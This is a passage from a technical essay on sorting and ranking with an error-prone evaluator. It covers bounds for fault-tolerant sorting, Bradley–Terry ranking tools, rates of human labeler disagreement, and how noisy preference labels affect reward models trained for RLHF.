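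Swapping positions doesn't remove a preference for length either, and findings differ on how common this bias is. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong bias in cheap models but none in the most capable ones. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers, and their measure of bias ranged from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Because the tests differ, a designer would need to check the specific judge on the task it will be used for.

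A different evaluator can reveal such mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. It can also help with neighbours in the ranking, since comparisons with other items provide no evidence about their order. Suppose two evaluators each get 5% of pairs wrong, independently of each other. They disagree on 9.5% of pairs, and when they agree, they are wrong 0.28% of the time. If a third evaluator with the same accuracy, also independent, settles the disagreements, the error rate falls to 0.7%. For 1,000 items, binary insertion would then need about 18,800 answers instead of 8,977.

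Using several evaluators works only if they make different mistakes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats a judge's consistency with itself and its agreement with other judges as separate measurements. Only agreement with others can expose a stable bias, and even that is limited if the judges share the bias. Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models improved less than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. They suggest that using different model families is not enough when all the models receive the same instructions.

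Suppose that all evaluators misjudge the same 2% of pairs and make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each has a total error rate of 5%. A majority vote of three evaluators is then wrong about 2.3% of the time. Adding more evaluators of the same kind can never bring the error rate below 2%.

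## Protection against a fixed number of wrong answers

The guarantees so far hold only with high probability, but if at most k answers are wrong, a method can guarantee the correct order no matter which ones are wrong.

When at most one answer is wrong (k = 1), the protection is simple and requires few extra questions. The designer sorts the items as usual and then asks again about every pair of neighbours in the sorted order.

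### Asking about the neighbours again

An incorrect ranking has at least one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, because a list in which every item beats the one before it is in order. A complete sort always compares neighbours directly, so if the ranking is wrong, the evaluator must have given a wrong answer about two items that ended up side by side.

In the earlier example, the evaluator wrongly preferred 3 to 8, and binary insertion produced 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12, 14. The misplaced 3 sits next to 8, the pivot in the misjudged comparison. A later item could land between them only if it beat 8 and lost to 3, which would take a second wrong answer.

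The check starts at the bottom of the list. The evaluator repeats the earlier answers about 2 and 4, 4 and 6, and 6 and 8, but now prefers 8 to 3. One of the two answers about 3 and 8 must be false. That is the one false answer allowed, so a third answer about 3 and 8 must be true and shows their correct order.

The evaluator was right about all the other neighbours, so 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 5, 7, 10, 12, 14 are two correctly sorted lists. Merging them takes seven questions and gives the true order, whereas moving only item 3 would leave 5 and 7 above 8. The check and the repair together take 12 questions.

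For 1,000 items, even an ideal sort needs 8,530 questions, and the check adds 999, or about 12%. Binary insertion can take up to 8,977 questions and a repair adds at most 1,000, so the total with the check never exceeds 10,976. Repeating every question until one answer has been given twice could take 17,955.

No method can do without the second answer about each pair of neighbours, because a single answer could be the false one.

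*Minimum and maximum against k lies* (2010) uses the same check for any k, asking about each pair of neighbours k + 1 times. If all k + 1 answers agree, at least one of them is true, so the order is right. If any answer disagrees, the method sorts again. This can happen at most k times, because each disagreement reveals a false answer. The goal is to find only the best and worst items, so the method sorts small groups, and a restart repeats the work for just one group.

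### If the evaluator repeats the mistake

An evaluator who always prefers 3 to 8 will pass the neighbour check. Comparing items two places apart takes eight more questions and exposes the mistake twice, because the evaluator prefers 6 to 3 and 8 to 5, while the sorted list ranks both pairs the other way.

When the evaluator makes a single persistent error, this second check misses it only if the two misjudged items are adjacent in the correct order. Suppose the ranking runs A, B, C, D from worst to best, and the evaluator wrongly prefers C to B. If A is actually better than C, or B is actually better than D, the check reveals the error. If neither is true, the correct order is A, C, B, D. The ranking is then wrong only in the order of two neighbours, and the designer needs a different evaluator to detect the swap.

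A persistent mistake is easier to detect than to trace. *The Solution Space of Sorting with Recurring Comparison Faults* (Damaschke, 2017) works out which orders remain possible after the evaluator has compared every pair. If one answer is false and the two items it compares are at least three ranks apart, only the true order remains possible. If they are two ranks apart, the answers about those items and the one between them form a cycle, and any of the three answers could be the false one.

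Damaschke proves that, with up to k persistent errors, comparing all items up to 2k + 1 places apart in a ranking is enough to confirm the order of pairs further apart. If at most k of the answers contradict the ranking, all those more distant pairs are in the right order. This is because two such items have at least 2k + 1 others between them in the ranking. At most k of those can be involved in a contradiction and at most k in a false answer, so at least one truly lies between the two.

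For 1,000 items and k = 1, this check adds at most 1,995 questions to the sort. With k = 10, it covers about 20,800 pairs. The full method, which also builds a ranking that passes the check, needs a number of comparisons proportional to n log n + kn + k² log n.

### Ulam's question

Research on this model began with a guessing game. In his 1976 autobiography, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam imagined someone who thinks of a number between one and a million and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Twenty questions are enough if all the answers are true. *Binary Search, the Ulam game and Coding Theory* quotes Ulam's harder version, in which the person may lie once or twice. Alfréd Rényi suggested a similar game.

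Placing a new item in a sorted list is equivalent to finding an unknown number by asking questions when a fixed number of the answers may be wrong. Each possible place in the list corresponds to a number. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues (1980) nearly solved this problem in *Coping with errors in binary search procedures* for questions that compare the unknown number with a chosen one.

Their lower limit comes from counting. If at most k of Q answers are false, each number can produce 1 + Q + Q(Q−1)/2 + … different sequences of answers, with one term for each possible number of false answers from 0 to k. Two numbers can't share a sequence, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. There are only 2^Q sequences, so

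n × (number of ways to place at most k false answers among Q) ≤ 2^Q

For a million numbers, this requires at least 25 questions with one lie and 29 with two.

The strategy gives every possible place a weight, which is the number of ways the remaining lies could fall among the remaining questions if the item belonged there. Once k answers, the most that can be lies, have contradicted a place, its weight is 1, and one more contradiction rules it out. Each question splits the total weight as evenly as possible. Several separate stretches of the list may remain at the end, and up to k extra questions narrow them down to one. In Ulam's game, the strategy guarantees success within 26 questions with one lie allowed and 31 with two.

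The next table shows how many questions it takes to place an item among 1,000 possible positions. The last column is for binary search that repeats each question until one answer has k + 1 votes.

| False answers allowed (k) | Fewest questions possible | Most that Rivest and colleagues need | Most with repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 32 |
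| 5 | 27 | 32 | 65 |
| 10 | 41 | 51 | 120 |

Rivest and colleagues summarise the number of questions needed when up to k answers are wrong as log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n, plus a term of order k log k. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) still gives k log log n as the number of extra questions needed for k lies.

Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, give an intuitive reason for the double logarithm. After 3 wrongly beat 8 in the example, it lost to 12 and then to 10, and it would have lost to every other item above 8. A wrong answer therefore leads to a long run of identical answers. In a normal search, the chance of r identical answers in a row is 2^−r, so a long run is suspicious. Their algorithm waits for a number of answers that grows with the logarithm of the search's length. If they form a suspicious run, it repeats the original question 2k + 1 times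 and takes the majority. A search takes about log₂ n questions, so each wrong answer wastes about log₂ log₂ n questions.

### Sorting when k answers are false

Sorting needs much more protection than a single search, because the false answers could affect any of the items. *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* (Long, 1992) reports the main lower bound, which Lakshmanan, Ravikumar and Ganesan proved a year earlier. To sort n items correctly despite up to k false answers, any method needs at least a number of comparisons proportional to n log n, plus k(n − 1) more.

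The extra term comes from the neighbours. Suppose the evaluator happens to answer everything correctly. If only k answers support the order of two neighbours, all k could be false and the designer couldn't rule out a swap. Each of the n − 1 pairs therefore needs k + 1 answers, and an ordinary sort provides one. For 1,000 items, the minimum is

8,530 + 999k

questions. That is 9,529 for one false answer and 18,520 for ten.

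Lakshmanan and colleagues proposed a method that needs a number of comparisons proportional to n log n + kn + k², where the k² term matters only if the false answers (k) outnumber the items (n). Long removed the k² term by inserting each item with the search from Rivest and colleagues. The search takes at most 8 ln n + 5k + 1 questions per item, so the total is proportional to n log n + kn. Under the bounds from Rivest and colleagues, sorting 1,000 items this way with k = 10 takes at most about 48,000 questions. Binary insertion that repeats every question until one answer has 11 votes could take nearly 99,000.

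Neighbouring items still need checking when the order is roughly known. Dagan and colleagues show that a good prior guess, such as a ranking from an existing reward model, can greatly reduce the n log n part of the question count, but the part proportional to kn remains. Confirming a ranking of 1,000 items that is already correct still takes 10,989 questions if up to ten answers could be false.

Sorting takes fewer questions if one kind of answer is always reliable. *Coping with erroneous information while sorting* (Lakshmanan, Ravikumar and Ganesan, 1991) also studies a version in which every "yes" is true and only a "no" can be false. Sorting then takes a number of questions proportional to n log n + k. This is because the sorter can ask "Is A better than B?" and, after a "no", "Is B better than A?" A single "yes" settles the order, and two "no" answers reveal a lie, so each lie wastes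 only two questions. This assumption doesn't fit human feedback well, because a person can wrongly say "yes" just as easily.

### Correcting a whole ranking

A person could instead point out an error in a complete ranking. Alon, Moran and Moran studied this protocol in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, a 2026 report for the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity. In each round, the system proposes a ranking of all n items. The person either confirms it or names two items that are in the wrong order. Up to k of the named pairs may actually be in the right order, and the system doesn't know k.

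The number of rounds needed is proportional to n log n + nk, the same formula as for comparisons. In ordinary sorting, the nk term arises because k + 1 answers have to confirm each pair of neighbours. Here, it arises because the system must propose a single consistent order. The neighbours need no separate checks, since the protocol assumes that a confirmation of the whole ranking is always true.

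This can take many rounds. If the items are arranged in a circle, with each one worse than the next, cutting the circle at any of its n links gives a possible true order. Every ranking the system proposes must break at least one link, and the person complains about a broken one. The complaint is false only if the true order is the one cut at that link, so the system can't rule out that order until it has received the complaint k + 1 times. Alon and colleagues prove that some true order therefore requires at least (n + 1)(k + 1)/2 rounds on average. If the system could predict each pair separately, even when the predictions formed a circle, the number of rounds would be proportional to only n log n + k.

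The method treats each ranking as a region of an n-dimensional cube, where an item's coordinate is its score. When every reply is true, the system proposes the ranking at the centre of gravity of the region that still fits the replies. Each reply then removes at least 1/e, or 37%, of the rankings still possible, by a theorem of Branko Grünbaum. For 1,000 items, the limit is about 12,900 rounds, more than the 8,977 comparisons of binary insertion. To allow for false replies, the system reduces the weight of the rankings that a reply contradicts instead of discarding them.

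The person's work also differs between the two protocols. In a sort, the person has to judge whichever pair the system chooses, even if it is a close call, whereas with a proposed ranking they choose the pair and can point to an obvious mistake. Correcting a ranking suits a short list of restaurants, the example Alon and colleagues use, but nobody can look over 1,000 robot clips in each round. A person who says the whole list is correct has implicitly judged every pair, so it is a strong assumption that this reply is always true.

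The protocol looks more promising when a few known features determine the ranking. If each item has d features and its score is a weighted sum of them, the number of rounds is at most proportional to d² log n + dk. For 1,000 items with ten features, the bound in the proof is about 2,300 rounds, plus 15 for each wrong answer. Alon and colleagues prove a minimum proportional to d log n + dk for some sets of items, so they don't know whether the d² factor is necessary.

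### Mistakes that grow with the questions

The main objection to assuming a fixed number k of wrong answers is that people usually make more mistakes when they answer more questions. Even at an error rate of one in 10,000, a sort of 1,000 items and its neighbour check have about a 26% chance of containing more than one wrong answer in total.

A larger k doesn't necessarily help. Protecting a sort of 1,000 items against one more wrong answer takes at least 999 more questions. If the evaluator is wrong more often than once in 999 answers, those questions add more than one mistake on average, so the expected number of mistakes stays above k. At an error rate of 5%, protecting against the 427 mistakes expected in an ideal sort takes at least 435,000 questions, which would contain nearly 22,000 mistakes.

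Planning for the worst case is also far too pessimistic when errors are random. The weighted search needs 39,000 answers for 1,000 items. At an error rate of 5%, around 1,950 of those answers are false, but they are spread over many questions. A guarantee that allows for all 1,950 falling on a single pair of neighbours requires almost two million answers.

Dagan and colleagues report that sorting is also possible if false answers never exceed a fixed share, below one half, of the answers given so far. However, it can take an impractical number of questions. If the share is 5%, a designer can be sure of the order of two neighbouring items only once more than 5% of all answers so far concern that pair. Each further pair therefore multiplies the total by at least 1/0.95, and confirming all 999 neighbouring pairs in a list of 1,000 items takes more than 10²² questions. Placing one item in a sorted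 list of n items still needs only a number of questions proportional to log n.

The fixed-error model works better for short tasks with a careful evaluator. Long cites a result that finding the best of n items when up to k answers are wrong takes exactly (k + 1)n − 1 comparisons in the worst case. If SortCMA ended with 15 candidates, 29 comparisons would be enough to find the best one despite one wrong answer. An evaluator with a 1% error rate would give at most one wrong answer in those 29 comparisons 97% of the time, but with a 5% error rate this falls to 57%.

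The neighbour check can be useful in longer sorts even without a guarantee. Most neighbours are close in quality, so the evaluator will often contradict an earlier answer, but these disagreements matter little. A badly misplaced item sits next to a pivot of very different quality, so if the first answer came from a lapse of attention, the evaluator should easily get the pair right the second time.

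## Fitting a statistical model to all the answers

A statistical model uses every answer at once, whereas the neighbour check uses its extra answers only to accept the sort or redo part of it. Fitting the model means finding the item scores that best explain the answers, then ranking the items by score. A sorting algorithm can still choose the questions, as in the repeated quicksort described earlier, but the model doesn't require one.

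### Two tools that keep every answer

Gwern Branwen wrote Resorter, a small command-line program, because people who rate films or books tend to bunch them near the top of the scale. Resorter has the user compare items in pairs and then spreads the items evenly over a chosen number of levels, five by default. According to the code in *Resorting Media Ratings*, the program stores each answer as a row containing the two items, with one win for the preferred item or half a win for each if they tie. Unlike in a sort, the user can skip a question or stop at any point.

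After each answer, Resorter fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the rows and calculates a standard error for every score. In every third round it starts with the item that has the largest standard error, and in the other rounds with a random item. It then pairs this item with whichever of its two neighbours in the current ranking has the larger standard error. Branwen added the random starts because the program seemed to get stuck when it always chose the most uncertain item.

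The default limit is n ln n + 1 questions, or 6,909 for 1,000 items. Putting them in full order would take 8,530 questions, but dividing them into five equal levels takes only about 2,300 in theory. The remaining questions can be used to check earlier answers.

With few answers, a plain Bradley–Terry fit can fail to give every item a finite score. If an item has won all its comparisons, for example, raising its score always improves the fit. In Branwen's demonstration with 23 anime titles, the average standard error never fell below 12,000, although the scores ran from about −21 to 23. The published code chooses its questions with a bias-reduced fit, which keeps the scores finite.

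Max Niederman built *Fullrank* as a Bayesian version of Resorter. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the scores before any answers arrive, which here is that they follow a normal distribution. It also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

P(A beats B) = Φ(s(A) − s(B))

where s is an item's score and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Fullrank saves the answers in a file and draws thousands of possible sets of scores that fit both the prior and the answers. If A ranks above B in 70% of the draws, the probability that A is better is about 70%. A single sort gives no such figure.

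Ideally, Fullrank would always choose the comparison whose result is hardest to predict. It approximates this by choosing the pair whose score gap has the least skewed distribution. Niederman found that this works well in practice but couldn't prove that it should, and knows of priors for which it fails.

The two formulas treat close items almost identically once their scales match, but they differ for distant ones. For a pair so far apart that Bradley–Terry predicts one upset in 900 comparisons, the normal formula predicts one in about 32,000. A lapse of attention on an easy pair therefore shifts the scores more in Fullrank. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a constant share of random answers, but neither tool does. Both tools treat repeated answers as independent.

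### Outvoting a wrong answer

Suppose a search tree sorts four clips, A, B, C and D, which arrive in order from best to worst. The evaluator correctly prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, but wrongly prefers D to A. The tree puts D at the top, so three of the six pairs are inverted. The four answers are consistent with each other, so they don't reveal the mistake. To check the ranking, a designer can ask the evaluator to compare D with B and with C, which the evaluator has not yet done.

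| Answers in the fit | Bradley–Terry ranking |
|---|---|
| The four from the sort | D, A, B, C |
| Also: B beats D | A, B and D level, then C |
| Also: C beats D | A and B level, then C and D level |

The fifth answer creates a circle in which D beats A, A beats B and B beats D. At least one of these three answers must be wrong, but the circle doesn't show which.

With the sixth answer included, the answer that D beats A contradicts three others taken together: A beats B, B beats C and C beats D. Every circle in the data includes the answer that D beats A, so reversing it removes all the contradictions, and reversing any other answer does not. In the fit, A and B score 1.1 points above C and D. The model gives A a 75% chance of beating D, which leaves a 25% chance for the evaluator's answer.

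The fitted model still gives A and B equal scores, because each won two of its three comparisons, even though the evaluator preferred A. The order that contradicts the fewest answers would be exactly right here.

### When there is nothing to outvote

Only the first row of that table applies to a complete sort. As explained earlier, the sort's answers never contradict each other and include a comparison of every pair of neighbours in its ranking, so a plain Bradley–Terry fit returns the same ranking, including any mistakes.

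A prior can change the ranking but doesn't reliably improve it. In the earlier example with ten items in a search tree, the evaluator gave 19 answers and was wrong only in preferring 3 to 8. A Bradley–Terry fit with a standard normal prior moves 3 back below 8, because 8 had won five comparisons and 3 had won only that one. But it also moves 7 above 8, reversing a correct answer. Without contradictions among the answers, nothing in the data shows which ones are wrong.

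Inferred pairs make this worse because the model treats them like real answers. In the four-clip example, the sort implies that D beats B and D beats C. Suppose the designer adds these two labels to the data and then asks the evaluator about the same pairs, and the evaluator says the opposite both times. The inferred labels cancel the real answers, and the fit ranks the clips A, D, B, C. This puts D, the worst clip, above two clips that the evaluator has just judged to be better.

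Resorter has a mild form of the same problem. If the user's file contains no ratings, it starts by recording a tie between each pair of adjacent items. For 1,000 items, that adds 999 ties that nobody reported, and they stay in the data.

OpenAI ran into a related problem with InstructGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per ranking. When OpenAI mixed the pairs into the data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted. OpenAI instead averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt, so that each ranking counted once.

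A designer could treat a long sort similarly. For 1,000 items sorted by binary insertion, a weight of 0.018 per label would give all the labels together the same weight as the evaluator's answers that produced them. A later answer from the evaluator would then count as much as 55 inferred labels and could help to correct them, though the weighting wouldn't reduce the share of false labels.

### A small network in place of a sort

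The Alignment Forum post that warned about single mistakes in a sort tried fitting a model to the comparisons instead. It trained a small neural network on a toy problem, using the Bradley–Terry loss. With perfect answers, the network learned the order after 20,000 training steps. It also recovered the order when 10% of the choices were random. When the preferences formed a cycle, it still gave a reasonable approximation, with the scores of the items near the cycle squeezed together.

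This is a good result, since items that people can't order consistently are probably close in value. But the test was easy in one respect, because the randomness was part of the choice procedure and the network probably saw the same pairs repeatedly, with new errors each time. A commenter pointed out that a network isn't necessary. Hodge decomposition splits any set of comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a part made up only of cycles.

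### How often people disagree

A reward model is also a statistical fit, but to much sparser data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response usually appears in only one comparison. Other answers about the same items therefore can't correct a mistake, and the reward model has to rely on answers about similar items. How well this works depends on how many of the labels are wrong.

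*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) gives 5–38% as a realistic range of error rates and cites studies in which human labelers disagreed about 25% of the time. The range comes from Sun and colleagues, who chose it for their simulations rather than measuring it. A 25% disagreement rate means that each labeler is wrong about 15% of the time if two labelers make independent mistakes at the same rate, and more often if they share some mistakes.

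Older measurements are similar. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired without a screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement varied with both the labeler and the comparison, from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. By a rough calculation, independent mistakes would have raised it to about 78%, so asking different people helped nearly as much as it could. Repeated votes from a single language model, described earlier, worked much less well. When the researchers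 discussed comparisons among themselves, their agreement rose to about 95%.

Asking people to confirm their answers may be much less useful. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain some of their choices. In four of each person's 20 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so having people compare them again might catch more mistakes.

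The same people agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public data set of chatbot answers, only 56.1% of the time. The data set's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and labelers.

Software estimates of wrong labels vary even more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to flag suspicious labels in five data sets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one, 47.8% in another and 39.0% in HH-RLHF. These figures are estimates, not measured errors, and a different method can give a very different figure. The program flagged 6.1% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which were made by a language model. *PLC-DPO* (2026) found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the UltraFeedback labels it checked.

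### What false labels do to a reward model

Rajaram and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels in human preference data for simulated robots, then trained agents on the altered data. They compared their own method, SARA, with three others. Preference Transformer learns a Bradley–Terry reward model, and a variant of it drops the labels that fit worst during training. DPPO trains the agent without a reward model. The table gives the average normalised score over the six main tasks.

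| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | Variant that drops labels | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

Rajaram and colleagues cite earlier work in which having 10% of the labels wrong did significant harm, but in their own tests the same error rate did little harm on average. The effect varied widely between tasks. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, DPPO's score fell by 73% when 20% of the labels were wrong but by less when 40% were wrong, so chance must have played a large part.

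SARA ignores which clip beat which. It puts all the winning clips in one group and all the losing clips in another, learns what the winners have in common, and rewards behaviour that resembles them. A clip that won by mistake has little influence if it differs from the other winners. The grouping wouldn't transfer directly to a sorted list, because every clip except the best and the worst both wins and loses.

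Sun and colleagues ran simulations with language models in which mistakes fell mainly on close pairs. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, the Bradley–Terry reward model did better than a simple classifier that predicts whether each response won its comparison. Above 10%, the classifier did better.

They also found that the choice of pairs to label matters. They took ten responses to each prompt and paired either the two in the middle of the quality ranking or the best and the worst. Training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. Sorting involves many comparisons between responses of similar quality, so the evaluator's direct answers alone may make poor training data. The inferred pairs add wide differences in quality, which may help explain why LiRE benefits from them.

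Accuracy tests can miss the damage from wrong labels. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping some of its labels at random. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by less than one percentage point. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at 16% flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half of the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, but the scores the reward model gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

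Another of Wu's results seems to conflict with the idea that mistakes on close pairs do little harm. Wu flipped 30% of the labels in three ways and counted how often the smaller model's preferences changed. Flipping labels at random changed 20% of the preferences, flipping the clearest pairs changed 23%, and flipping the closest pairs changed 40%, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random.

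But Wu reversed every label in the closest 30%, which left no correct labels on close pairs to offset the false ones. A Bradley–Terry evaluator gets at most half of such pairs wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested Bradley–Terry noise, which made 33.6% of 300,000 labels false. Performance improved with scale in the same way as without noise, though the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the errors to average out. Counting ranks may therefore understate the harm if an evaluator consistently misjudges close pairs, for example because of a preference for longer answers.

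Random grades can also reduce a model's accuracy more than small shifts in the grades do. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) altered the graded preferences used to train a reward model. With the original grades, the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark was 84.3%. Shifting the grades gave accuracies between 80.8% and 84.6%, while replacing half of them with random grades lowered accuracy to 75.7%.

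### Corrections for noisy labels and rankings

Researchers test most methods for correcting false labels by flipping the labels on a fixed share of pairs at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol. *PLC-DPO*, which estimates the chance that each label is wrong, also uses it. With 20% of labels flipped, its average estimate was 47% for the flipped labels and 20% for the others, which is useful but far from a clean separation.

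The false labels from a sort cluster on a few misplaced items, so they are not independent. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) comes somewhat closer to this pattern by flipping labels according to the length of the answers, which creates a consistent bias towards shorter ones. But that bias affects many items, each only slightly.

The method of Pan and colleagues might work better for misplaced clips. It compares each rating with the ratings of similar items and can leave out ratings that don't fit. A clip that a sort has put far too high should stand out if similar clips are ranked correctly. Pan and colleagues did not test the method on sorted data.

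*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* includes the test that most resembles a sorting mistake. The method fits rankings of four answers with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model picks the best of the four with probabilities that depend on their scores, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. To allow for errors, the method trains on

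(1 − ρ) × loss on the given ranking + ρ × loss on the worst-case ranking

where ρ is a small number that the designer chooses. The worst-case ranking is the one that the model currently considers least likely. It is simply the four answers in reverse order of their current scores, so finding it takes one sort and not a search through every possible order.

The researchers damaged the training rankings in two ways. They either swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings, which inverts one of the six pairs, or moved a lower-ranked answer to the top, which inverts up to three pairs, all involving that answer. The table shows how well the larger of the two main models then ranked new answers, measured by Kendall's tau. The first results column covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs.

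| Training rankings | DPO | Rankings, no correction | Rankings, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong answer on top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong answer on top in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping the closest neighbours in every ranking did little harm. Five of the six pairs in each list were still correct, whereas Wu's reversed pairs had no other labels about the same answers to offset them. Misplacing the top answer in every list ruined most of the training, and the correction recovered only a small part of the loss. The correction's benefit also depends on choosing ρ well. At ρ = 0.10, this model did worse in all four rows than it did with no correction.

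The damage in this experiment was clustered within each list, as it is after a sorting mistake, but it couldn't spread because each list had only four items and no misplaced answer served as a pivot for later ones. Mistakes probably did spread in LiRE's noise test, but that test didn't include any correction.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) builds rankings from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Its guarantees assume that the ratings contain no errors, and it doesn't test the effect of wrong ratings.

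*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree to generate answers, not to sort them. A language model writes several continuations of the same opening, then several continuations of each of those, so many of the finished answers share a beginning. Evaluators compare random pairs of these answers. A judgment about one answer should therefore also give the reward model information about others with the same beginning.

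Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on about 20,000 comparisons for each of three tasks, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Language models trained with the tree-structured data won 65% of head-to-head comparisons against those trained with independently written answers. The evaluator also had about 21% less text to read per answer, not counting the shared openings. Their theory assumes that the noise in each comparison is independent, and they added no wrong answers to the data. The links that let one judgment inform the scores of related answers could also spread a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.
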